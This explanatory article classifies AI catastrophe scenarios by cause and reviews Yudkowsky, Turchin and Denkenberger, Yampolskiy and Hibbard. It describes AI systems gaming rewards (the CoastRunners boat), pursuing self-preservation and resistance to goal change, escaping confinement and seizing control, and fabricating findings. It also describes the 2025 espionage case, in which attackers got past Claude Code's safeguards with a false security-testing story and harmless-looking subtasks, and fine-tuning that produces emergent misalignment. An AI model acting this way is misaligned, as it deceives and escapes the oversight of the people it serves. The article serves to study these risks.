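# Classifying AI catastrophe scenarios by cause: unfriendliness, failed friendliness, bugs and indifference

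## The four causes and where the division comes from

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause a catastrophe for several different reasons. Its builders might want it to do harm, or might not care whether it did. They might mean well but give it the wrong goal. A chip or a line of code might fail. Or the system might pursue a goal unrelated to people and harm them because they are in the way. Writers on AI risk have drawn such distinctions since at least 2001, largely because the way to prevent a failure depends heavily on its cause.

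No single founding paper states exactly these four causes. They come mainly from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Roman Yampolskiy, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, whose terms overlap without matching. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, supplied much of the vocabulary. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that appeared online in 2018, came closest to the division itself. The four causes are:

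- Unfriendliness: the builders meant the system to do harm or never tried to make it safe.
- Failed friendliness: the builders meant the system to benefit people but gave it, or trained into it, a goal that departs from what they meant.
- A bug: a hardware or software fault makes the system act otherwise than its design specifies.
- Indifference: the system's goal gives humans no weight, so that harm to them is a side effect.

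Unfriendliness covers both malice, as when a terrorist builds a weapon, and neglect, as when a company never asks whether its system could hurt anyone. In failed friendliness, the builders do ask, but they give the machine a goal that differs from what they had in mind, and it does exactly what that goal requires. With a bug, the machine departs from its goal, which may be exactly right. Indifference fits slightly awkwardly with the other three because it describes the content of a goal without explaining how the goal came to have that content.

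Two broader terms overlap with these four causes. Misalignment is any difference between the goals a system pursues and those its developers intended, whatever its cause. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system.

### One failure with four causes

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its water supply. The system reads the sensors and controls the pumps and valves. One morning it shuts the main to one district and keeps it shut.

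Suppose a contractor who wrote the control software had quarreled with the city and added an instruction to cut off the district on a certain date. The software does what its author designed it to do, so the cause is unfriendliness. The remedy concerns who may write and install the software and who reads it before it goes into service.

In this version, the contractor is honest, and the city tells the system to minimize waterborne disease. The district has old pipes and more than its share of infections. People who get no water from the main can't catch anything from it, so closing the valve brings the number of recorded infections down to zero. Everyone meant well and every part works, so the cause is failed friendliness. The city needs a goal that treats people without water as a loss, and it needs tests on cases where fewer recorded infections don't mean healthier residents.

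The goal could also be good but corrupted by a bug. Suppose the system must maintain a minimum flow of water into every district, and it stores the minimum for this one as 64. In binary, 64 is a one followed by six zeros, so flipping that one bit in a memory chip turns it into 0. The system then has no minimum to maintain for the district and sends the water elsewhere. Error-correcting memory would have caught the error, and so would comparing the figure with a second copy.

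Or the system may work for a factory. Its goal is the factory's output, which depends on water, so it counts the district's water use only as water that the factory doesn't get. The cause is indifference, since nobody wished the residents harm and no chip failed, although a strict reader could also blame the builders for neglect. The remedy is to give the residents some weight in the goal, or to set a minimum water supply that the system may not cut.

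The residents can't tell these cases apart, and neither could an engineer who saw only the record of valve movements. But a remedy for one cause doesn't work for the others. Error-correcting memory would preserve the attacker's instruction just as it would any other. A reviewer looking for sabotage would find none in the disease-minimizing system. Rewording the goal wouldn't restore a number that a chip has lost. A hand-operated valve that the system can't control would limit the damage in all four cases, but it wouldn't remove the cause.

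Turchin and Denkenberger accept that an accident usually combines errors at several levels, from lax regulation and shortsighted managers down to programmers and operators, and they cite the Chernobyl disaster and the crash of an Uber self-driving car. But they argue that most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. Sorting by cause depends heavily on this claim, and their own example shows that the main contributor can be hard to identify. They first use the Uber crash to illustrate human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, and later to show that the car's ability to recognize pedestrians needed improvement. Both readings are reasonable, but they call for different fixes.

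### Goals, power and the scale of a catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophe as a global event that ends in human extinction or the end of civilization. A district losing its water would be an emergency, but not a catastrophe in this sense. They set aside technological unemployment, accidents with self-driving cars, and the wider class of existential risks, which also includes drastic damage to humanity's future potential.

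Dependence on computers connects the small scale to the large one. Power generation, transport and food production could once carry on without computers. Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to lose that ability completely. Switching off the computers would then leave people without food, heating or medication. But they doubt that a computer virus with some AI in it would cause extinction if it hit only one kind of target. They worry more about many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computerized system.

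An AI agent is a system that chooses its actions to reach a goal, and it need not be especially clever. Turchin and Denkenberger count a robotic car as an agent to some degree because it has a main goal of travelling from one place to another, predicts what will happen on the road, including the results of its own actions, and keeps revising its route. Arriving is the car's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Taking the next left turn is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because the turn helps it arrive.

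Yudkowsky called these supergoals and subgoals. In his account, if outcome X is desirable and the system predicts that Y leads to X, then Y becomes desirable too, for as long as X stays desirable and the prediction holds. He used the term "subgoal stomp" for a failure in which the means override the end. For example, a machine asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns all the matter in the universe into computing hardware.

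AI systems with very different final goals can have the same instrumental goals. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recount Stephen Omohundro's argument that goal-seeking systems will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, since all of this helps with almost any aim. Turchin and Denkenberger extend the argument by comparing a paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is more paperclips, with a smile maximizer, whose builders wanted happy people and told it to count smiles, and with a truly benevolent AI. They argue that all three would behave in almost the same way early in their development, because none would yet have had the time or resources to start on its final goal. If that is right, an observer could not identify the cause of a coming catastrophe from the system's early behaviour.

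The most extreme scenarios involve a superintelligence and a singleton. Burden and colleagues report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". A singleton is a single agent or authority that controls the world at the highest level. In the baseline story that Turchin and Denkenberger adopt from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, one AI system gains the ability to improve itself, quickly surpasses every other system and becomes a singleton.

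They have doubts about that story. They roughly guess that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI and that these would succeed at even intervals over two years. That leaves about seven days between successes (730 days divided by 100), which may be too short for the leader to gain a decisive advantage. Several systems might then gain power together. The figures are guesses and the even spacing is assumed for simplicity, but the calculation shows how much the singleton assumption depends on a long lead.

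### From Friendly AI to a catalogue of failures

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had founded in 2000 and which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. By "Friendly AI" he meant the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The capitalised "Friendly" is a technical term that refers to a set of outward behaviours, not any particular design for producing them.

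His glossary already contains much of the later division. It defines an unFriendly AI as one that was not designed on Friendly AI principles, or one that has undergone a catastrophic failure of Friendliness. A failure of Friendliness is a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly system to take one or more unFriendly actions, perhaps because of an error in its supergoals or a mistaken belief about the world. It becomes catastrophic when the system stops wanting to be Friendly, or when the error disables whatever would have corrected it. In 2001, then, "unFriendly" covered both systems whose builders never tried to make them Friendly and well-designed systems that went wrong. The four-cause division keeps the word for systems whose builders never tried or wanted harm, and calls the good design gone wrong "failed friendliness".

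The book also covers technical problems, but draws the category's boundaries differently. Yudkowsky wrote of "non-malicious mistakes", in which a system fails to achieve its own supergoals because of a bad prediction or a factual error. He thought these were among the least frightening failures, partly because a system that still has the right goals will learn from its mistakes, and partly because all mistakes become less likely as a system grows more intelligent. He also expected milder failures to come first, with perhaps a hundred innocent mistakes before the first failure of Friendliness, several dozen crashes before a catastrophic failure, and several dozen glaring catastrophic failures before one that nobody notices in the code. On this reasoning, if the people watching have never seen an innocent mistake cause a catastrophic failure, then probably none has.

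He also considered the reverse case, in which a technical mistake produces a system with the wrong goal. An innocent error might corrupt the whole goal system while the AI is still too immature to find the damage. The programmers might miss it too, and it might surface only once the AI is clever enough to conceal it. For hardware faults, he proposed a "flight recorder", a complete log of inputs, keystrokes and code changes from which engineers could rebuild the AI's state at any moment and check that radiation had never flipped a bit.

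This is a historical source more than a current one. Burden and colleagues note that Yudkowsky now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. His vocabulary has shifted as well. Yudkowsky, in *Friendly AI*, a later encyclopedia entry, applies "UnFriendly AI" to a system that is specifically not aimed at humane objectives, and his example is a paperclip maximizer. On that usage indifference is just a form of unfriendliness. (A rock, he adds, is neither Friendly nor UnFriendly.)

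Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of human extinction scenarios and related hazards, lists a "badly programmed superintelligence" alongside nuclear holocaust. Others later divided programmers' mistakes further. Yudkowsky (2008) separated philosophical failure, choosing the wrong target, from technical failure, building a system that does not work as its builders assumed. Yampolskiy (2015) sorted dangerous systems by when the danger arose and whether its cause lay inside or outside the system.

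Turchin drew his own chart of failures and showed it in Moscow in June 2015. It followed an AI system from the period before self-improvement, through its escape from confinement, to its takeover of the world. For the period after the takeover, he distinguished plainly unfriendly goal systems from friendly ones with a flaw. He added systems that halt because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem.

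Turchin's paper with Denkenberger grew out of that chart. Its main table arranges risks by the power of the AI and by whose agency is behind the harm, but its later sections are divided roughly by cause, with separate sections on non-aligned AI, failures of benevolent AI, technical faults and philosophical halting.

Turchin and Denkenberger's section on non-aligned AI covers an AI that ignores humanity and turns its attention to space, an AI that kills people for resources, and an AI whose creators deliberately programmed it to be evil. Indifference is therefore one kind of non-aligned AI in their paper, not a family of its own. The deliberately evil AI is a slightly odd fit, since they describe it as "perfectly aligned", by which they can only mean aligned with its makers. The four-cause division separates these cases, putting builders who want harm under unfriendliness and goals that leave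 people out under indifference. This makes sense if the purpose is to choose remedies, because a background check might stop a contractor with a grudge but would do nothing about an indifferent AI.

Philosophical halting is not one of the four causes. A very advanced system might reason its way to a standstill. For instance, it could notice that no observed fact proves any goal to be the right one and conclude that its own goals are arbitrary. If it ran the world's infrastructure by then, everything under its control would stop too. Turchin and Denkenberger rate halting at this late stage as a low-probability event, so leaving it out makes a scheme built around the main dangers only slightly less complete.

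Turchin and Denkenberger's paper also differs from the four causes in that its sections on benevolent AI, technical faults and halting deal mostly with an AI that already rules the world. Failures of weaker systems appear earlier in the paper, grouped by other features, such as the kind of target. For example, computer errors in nuclear warning systems come under narrow AI (systems capable in only one domain), not under technical faults. Applying the four causes to systems of every size, as the water example does, therefore extends the scheme beyond Turchin and Denkenberger's use of it.

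### Why the authors wanted a full list

Turchin and Denkenberger thought public debate focused either on mild harms such as unemployment or on extinction caused by a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. They called many of the risks in between "orphaned", meaning that the literature had once described them but current discussion left them out. They suggested that some risks are more fashionable than others, and that some are neglected because of quarrels between groups of researchers. Their examples of neglected risks included viruses with narrow AI, war between AI systems and the halting of a late-stage AI.

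Turchin and Denkenberger also had a reason from probability theory. A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in, has to start with the full range of plausible hypotheses, because evidence can't raise the probability of a scenario that nobody listed. Listing a scenario doesn't make it likely, though. They left estimating relative probabilities to future work, so their catalogue of several dozen scenarios is not a ranking.

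They concluded that no single solution can cover all the risks of AI. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not carry over to narrow AI, which depends mainly on the people who use it. They suggested relying on antivirus companies to counter a virus with narrow AI, or switching off the most vulnerable systems in time. Even a successful ban on AI would leave other global dangers, including engineered pathogens that they thought an advanced AI might be the best way to control.

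They also argued that the number of known failure modes suggests there are more to come. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely one divides them. Someone could turn several dozen into several hundred without discovering a new danger. The conclusion about remedies needs only two scenarios for which no single safeguard can address both causes, such as the contractor's hidden instruction and the flipped bit.

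## Unfriendliness: systems never meant to be safe

Some AI systems are unfriendly from the start because someone built them to do harm, as the contractor did with the city's water software. Others become unfriendly later, when someone steals a safe system, tampers with it or retrains it. Still others are unfriendly because a company or an army skipped the safety work to save time or money. The original builders of an altered system did try to make it safe, so the case belongs here only if whoever altered it also counts as a builder. That seems fair, since from then on the system does what that person wanted.

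### Building, turning and neglecting

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent AI. They range from armies, governments and criminals to unethical safety researchers who might build a problematic system to justify their funding. Most want an advantage over somebody else. Only the doomsday cults want to end the world, so for the others a global catastrophe would go further than they intended. For example, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a state might build a virus with some AI in it to wreck an enemy's infrastructure, and the virus might later spread worldwide by accident.

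Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, described several ways to turn a system to harm. Before release, anyone with access to the project, including testers and janitors, could alter the software or feed it unsafe training data. After release, a hacker could reverse one sign in the function that scores outcomes, so that a system meant to cure cancer would try to maximize the number of cases. If a cosmic ray reversed the same sign, it would be a bug. A user could also lie to the system or order it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy expected developers to sell off-the-shelf AI to which the buyer only had to add goals, which would make all this much easier.

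People can neglect safety without ill will. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety are "rationally" taking a risk, with the word in quotation marks because these owners ignore how many others are doing the same. If, for illustration, 100 teams each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one team causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A risk that looks small to each team can therefore be large for everyone else.

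Competition makes neglect more likely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that companies fighting for market share, or armed forces preparing for cyberwar, may find that AI systems perform better with more autonomy. They may then grant it without good guarantees that the systems are safe. A company's willful indifference is also harder to recognise than malice, because the company can usually point to some safety work.

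### Yampolskiy's argument about malice

Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, although most work in the field dealt with poor design. He argued that a malicious team can build in on purpose any mistake an honest team might make by accident, from a harmful goal to a coding error, and can combine these mistakes as it likes. He concluded that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

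Yampolskiy also responded to critics of AI safety research who argued that the supposed dangers are side effects that may never appear, depending on how engineers build future systems. He pointed out that this argument can't reassure anyone about a system designed to cause harm. Better engineering makes accidental side effects less likely, but it also makes deliberately harmful systems more effective.

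The answer to the critics seems right. The main argument is weaker because it only concerns the worst case. It implies that the most harmful system anyone could build on purpose would be at least as harmful as the worst accident. It doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build that system, which a ranking of causes must also take into account. The argument also leaves out that many faults, such as crashing or making things up, would make a system less useful to an attacker.

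A malicious builder also needs the ability to make the system work, enough secrecy to finish it, and a lead over the people defending against it. Bengio argues that the fastest route to a catastrophic AI is for someone with the skills and means to build one intentionally. He observes that people who want to commit mass murder are somewhat rare, and that individuals generally lack the means. A nuclear bomb, for example, takes enormous capital and expertise. He fears that a public recipe for a dangerous AI, together with cheap hardware, would give individuals the means.

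In biology, the obstacle has held so far. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and adds that the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build and deploy a lethal biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that renting a powerful AI could give that expertise to malicious but otherwise average people. Evidence from computer hacking and from a biology laboratory bears directly on this worry.

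### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

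The attackers lied to the model, much as Yampolskiy had imagined, and did not steal or retrain it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. In one sequence the company describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

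This case supports Yampolskiy's concern about what a malicious person can now do. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools, and Anthropic expects that less experienced groups could attempt attacks on this scale. But this group was professional and well resourced, so the case doesn't show that a novice could do the same. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by reporting login credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check all its results, so the model's fault hindered its malicious users.

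The attackers' sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Its investigators also used AI, relying extensively on Claude to analyse the data.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its model and safeguards, and which sees only how people use its own models. The 80–90% figure is an estimate of the AI's share of the work, not of its success rate, and espionage against 30 organisations is far less serious than a global catastrophe. I still expect this division of labour to matter for larger attacks, because skilled operators are scarce and the AI left them with only minutes of work.

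### Novices in a biology laboratory

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work.

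In a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and the leading LLMs, without the usual safety classifiers, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

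The trial could easily have missed a real effect of the LLMs, because the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% and far fewer people finished. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that LLM access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a slight handicap to a substantial benefit. Participants with LLMs also tended to get further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

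Part of the problem was that the models gave bad advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent incorrect advice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

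LLMs help much more when the work stays on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study with eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. On one virology test, the Hindustan Times article reports, novices with LLMs scored 28% and experts 22%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices apparently got only part of the models' potential benefit. If so, people could gain a lot by learning to use the models better, even if the models stop improving.

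Evidence on newer models is more limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices only had to write a plan, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the sample was small and one participant was a significant outlier, so the result can't rule out such help.

More skill among novices wouldn't raise the danger by the same amount, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that LLMs made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

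Trained biologists may be the greater concern, since they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. According to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a New York Times analysis from September 2026, Anthropic blocked several attempts to use its models that may have been aimed at turning pathogens into weapons. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. But Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on the risk.

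### Retraining a safe model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, and on questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave users dangerous advice or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear in a version they trained on secure code.

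How often misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

Later work has confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it and extended it from code to incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models twice each, only two showed it both times. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).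 *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study, by Dickson, that found a misalignment rate well under 1% in open models.

A single rate can also hide what kind of misalignment a model has. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each combination only once.

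These experiments suggest that an attacker who trains a model to do one harmful thing can make it harmful in other ways without extra work. This partly supports Yampolskiy's point that malicious design can include other faults. But an attacker usually wants an obedient tool, and a model hostile to everyone may be hostile to the attacker too. The experiments also measured what models wrote in answer to test prompts, which is weak evidence of what they would do with real power.

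Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early to avoid broad misalignment. They found that models usually learn the task before they become broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where broad misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This remedy depends on the builder's intentions, because a careful company could use it but someone who wants a hostile model would keep training.

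### Keeping dangerous systems out of the wrong hands

Better methods for setting an AI's goals don't stop someone who wants to cause harm, and a model that follows its user's instructions more faithfully may be more useful to a malicious user. Prevention therefore has to limit what such people can obtain, deter them from using it, or reduce the damage they can do.

A developer can start by restricting access. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. A short list of approved users would have hindered the espionage group, which got its access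 by telling the model a false story. Such a list wouldn't stop an approved tester who turned malicious, or a thief who used a tester's account.

Access limits also depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic could ban the espionage group because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had copied the weights and run the model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no account to ban, and the group could have retrained the model to be more compliant. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research in which even small amounts of fine-tuning data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Most other safeguards against misuse therefore depend on protecting the weights from theft.

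Some developers publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Pistono and Yampolskiy pointed out that open code lets more people find and fix problems, but also lets people who couldn't have built an AI themselves turn a safe one into a malevolent one. Restricting a capability in the best closed models helps only until an open model matches it.

Open models still trailed closed ones in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026). The gap in points doesn't measure how many months defenders have, and a general index may be a poor guide to a model's ability in hacking or biology.

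Criminal law can deter some of the people on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list. Yampolskiy thought very little could be done about malevolent AI until governments recognised its purposeful creation as a crime. Enikos reports that Amodei has proposed banning the use of AI to produce biological weapons, and banning companies from letting their users do so. The second ban would cover negligent companies as well as malicious users. But a law would do little to deter a cult that wants everyone to die, or a state that exempts its own military. Yampolskiy also noted how hard it would be to distinguish a malevolent AI from a more effective weapon system.

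Rules should work better against neglect, since a company that cuts corners to save money has something to lose. The rules have to cover its competitors too, because a company that slows down alone may lose its market to one that doesn't. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that only measures affecting the whole of society, rather than any one party, can prevent an arms race.

Stronger defences work whichever AI the attacker used. A biological attacker, for example, needs physical materials, and Homeland Security Newswire lists a report in *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its tasks include helping to develop vaccines and preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The same article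 reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends combining restricted access, screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, deterrence and response.

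## Failed friendliness: systems given a flawed benign goal

Keeping AI away from malicious people doesn't help when well-meaning builders give it the wrong goal. The city that told its water system to minimize recorded infections asked for the wrong thing, with no attacker involved. Builders can also ask for the right thing and get a system that learns to pursue something else. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, called the first mistake a philosophical failure and the second a technical failure.

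### Philosophical and technical failure

In a philosophical failure, the builders choose a goal that would help nobody even if the AI achieved it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who makes communism an AI's goal, and points out that the first communists sincerely expected workers to live better under it. If the programmer instead gave the AI the goal of human welfare, along with a belief that communism promotes it, the AI could drop the belief when the evidence turned against it. But if communism itself is the goal, the AI has no reason to reconsider, however badly people fare, because its goal leaves out the welfare that communism was supposed to bring.

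In a technical failure, the system doesn't work as its builders think it does, because they have misunderstood their own code. As with most software bugs, the machine executes the code faithfully, but a bug makes the system depart from its design, while in a technical failure the system can follow its design exactly and the builders are wrong about what the design will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and the network then classified another 100 photos correctly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report and warns that the story may be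 apocryphal. The mechanism is real, though, and an ordinary test can miss the problem if the test data has the same flaw as the training data, as the 100 test photos did.

Researchers now use two other terms for much the same failures. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended result. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for points. The AI learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal that fits the training conditions but departs from the intended goal elsewhere, even though the reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin was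 always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, their agents often ran past it to the end.

Specification gaming roughly matches philosophical failure, and goal misgeneralization technical failure. The boat's designers knew they wanted it to win the race and chose points as a convenient proxy, so their mistake is hard to call philosophical. Yudkowsky wrote that his categories were fuzzy and could overlap, partly because working out what one wants often takes technical understanding. The reward a system earns while misbehaving helps to tell the cases apart. The circling boat earned a high reward, so the reward needed fixing. The CoinRun agents earned no reward for running past the coin, so the reward was fine and the training levels needed more variety.

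In a commentary printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the philosopher Colin Allen compared the distinction to the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but useless. He also argued that the likely failures depend on how engineers build the system, and that explicit reasoning would bring different risks from emergent, bottom-up processes. This second point has held up well. Today's leading systems learn most of their behaviour from data, so their builders can't check the goal by reading the code.

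### The smile maximizer and Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky's main target was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

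Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as smiling. If it did, a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a simpler version, a smile maximizer that only counts smiles.

Suppose the AI is scored on smiles and can divide 100 units of effort between medical care and printing smiles. Each unit of care yields 1 unit of welfare and 1 smile, while each unit of printing yields 3 smiles and no welfare. If the AI puts x units into printing and the rest into care, its score rises to 100 + 2x smiles while welfare falls to 100 − x.

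| Use of the 100 units | Smiles counted | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All medical care | 100 | 100 |
| Half care, half printing | 200 | 50 |
| All printing | 300 | 0 |

Before the AI can print, it can only provide care, and smiles measure welfare perfectly. Once it can print, each unit it moves from care to printing gains two smiles and lowers welfare by one unit, so it moves them all. Its goal stays the same throughout, but a tester who watched it only before it could print would have seen an excellent medical system.

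Hibbard read a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter and objected by email on 5 June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed a network like the Army's, that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of his idea, and that he had since replaced the idea with a better one. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces wouldn't fool them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario was contradictory because its AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human face.

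Yudkowsky's reply of 12 June distinguished telling two pictures apart, which any computer can do by comparing their pixels, from deciding whether both count as smiles. The second task takes a rule, and many different rules fit the same training examples. His later essay *Magical Categories* counts the possible rules for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. Each image could count as a smile or not, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of the number of images. A thousand labelled photos settle the answer for only those thousand images. For all the others, the answer depends on how the system generalizes, and more computing power doesn't by itself make it generalize as its builders would wish.

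Three days after that email, Hibbard answered that people face the same problem and solve it, since they agree on most classifications well enough to understand one another. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn their consensus, and people very clearly agree that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. In his newer design, from 2004, one set of processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. Another set would learn how to act, rewarded by that happiness.

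Hibbard argues, in effect, that printed smiles wouldn't count. Suppose a unit of effort yields one smile through medical care or three through printing, and the AI's recognizer accepts a fraction p of the printed ones. Printing then yields 3p smiles that count, so medical care yields more as long as p is below one third, which is an easy standard to meet. If a unit of effort could print a million smiles, p would have to be below one in a million. A very good recognizer might manage that for pictures chosen at random, but the AI would look for pictures that the recognizer accepts and print those.

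Yudkowsky also argued that even with a perfect concept of a smile, the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then start making copies. He thought the 2004 design would fail in a similar way, because the AI could mass-produce things that resembled programmers expressing agreement.

Hibbard eventually conceded something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that his AI would have modified people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this the true error in his idea and said it made the argument over smiley faces moot, though he never accepted that his AI would have confused a smiley face with a person.

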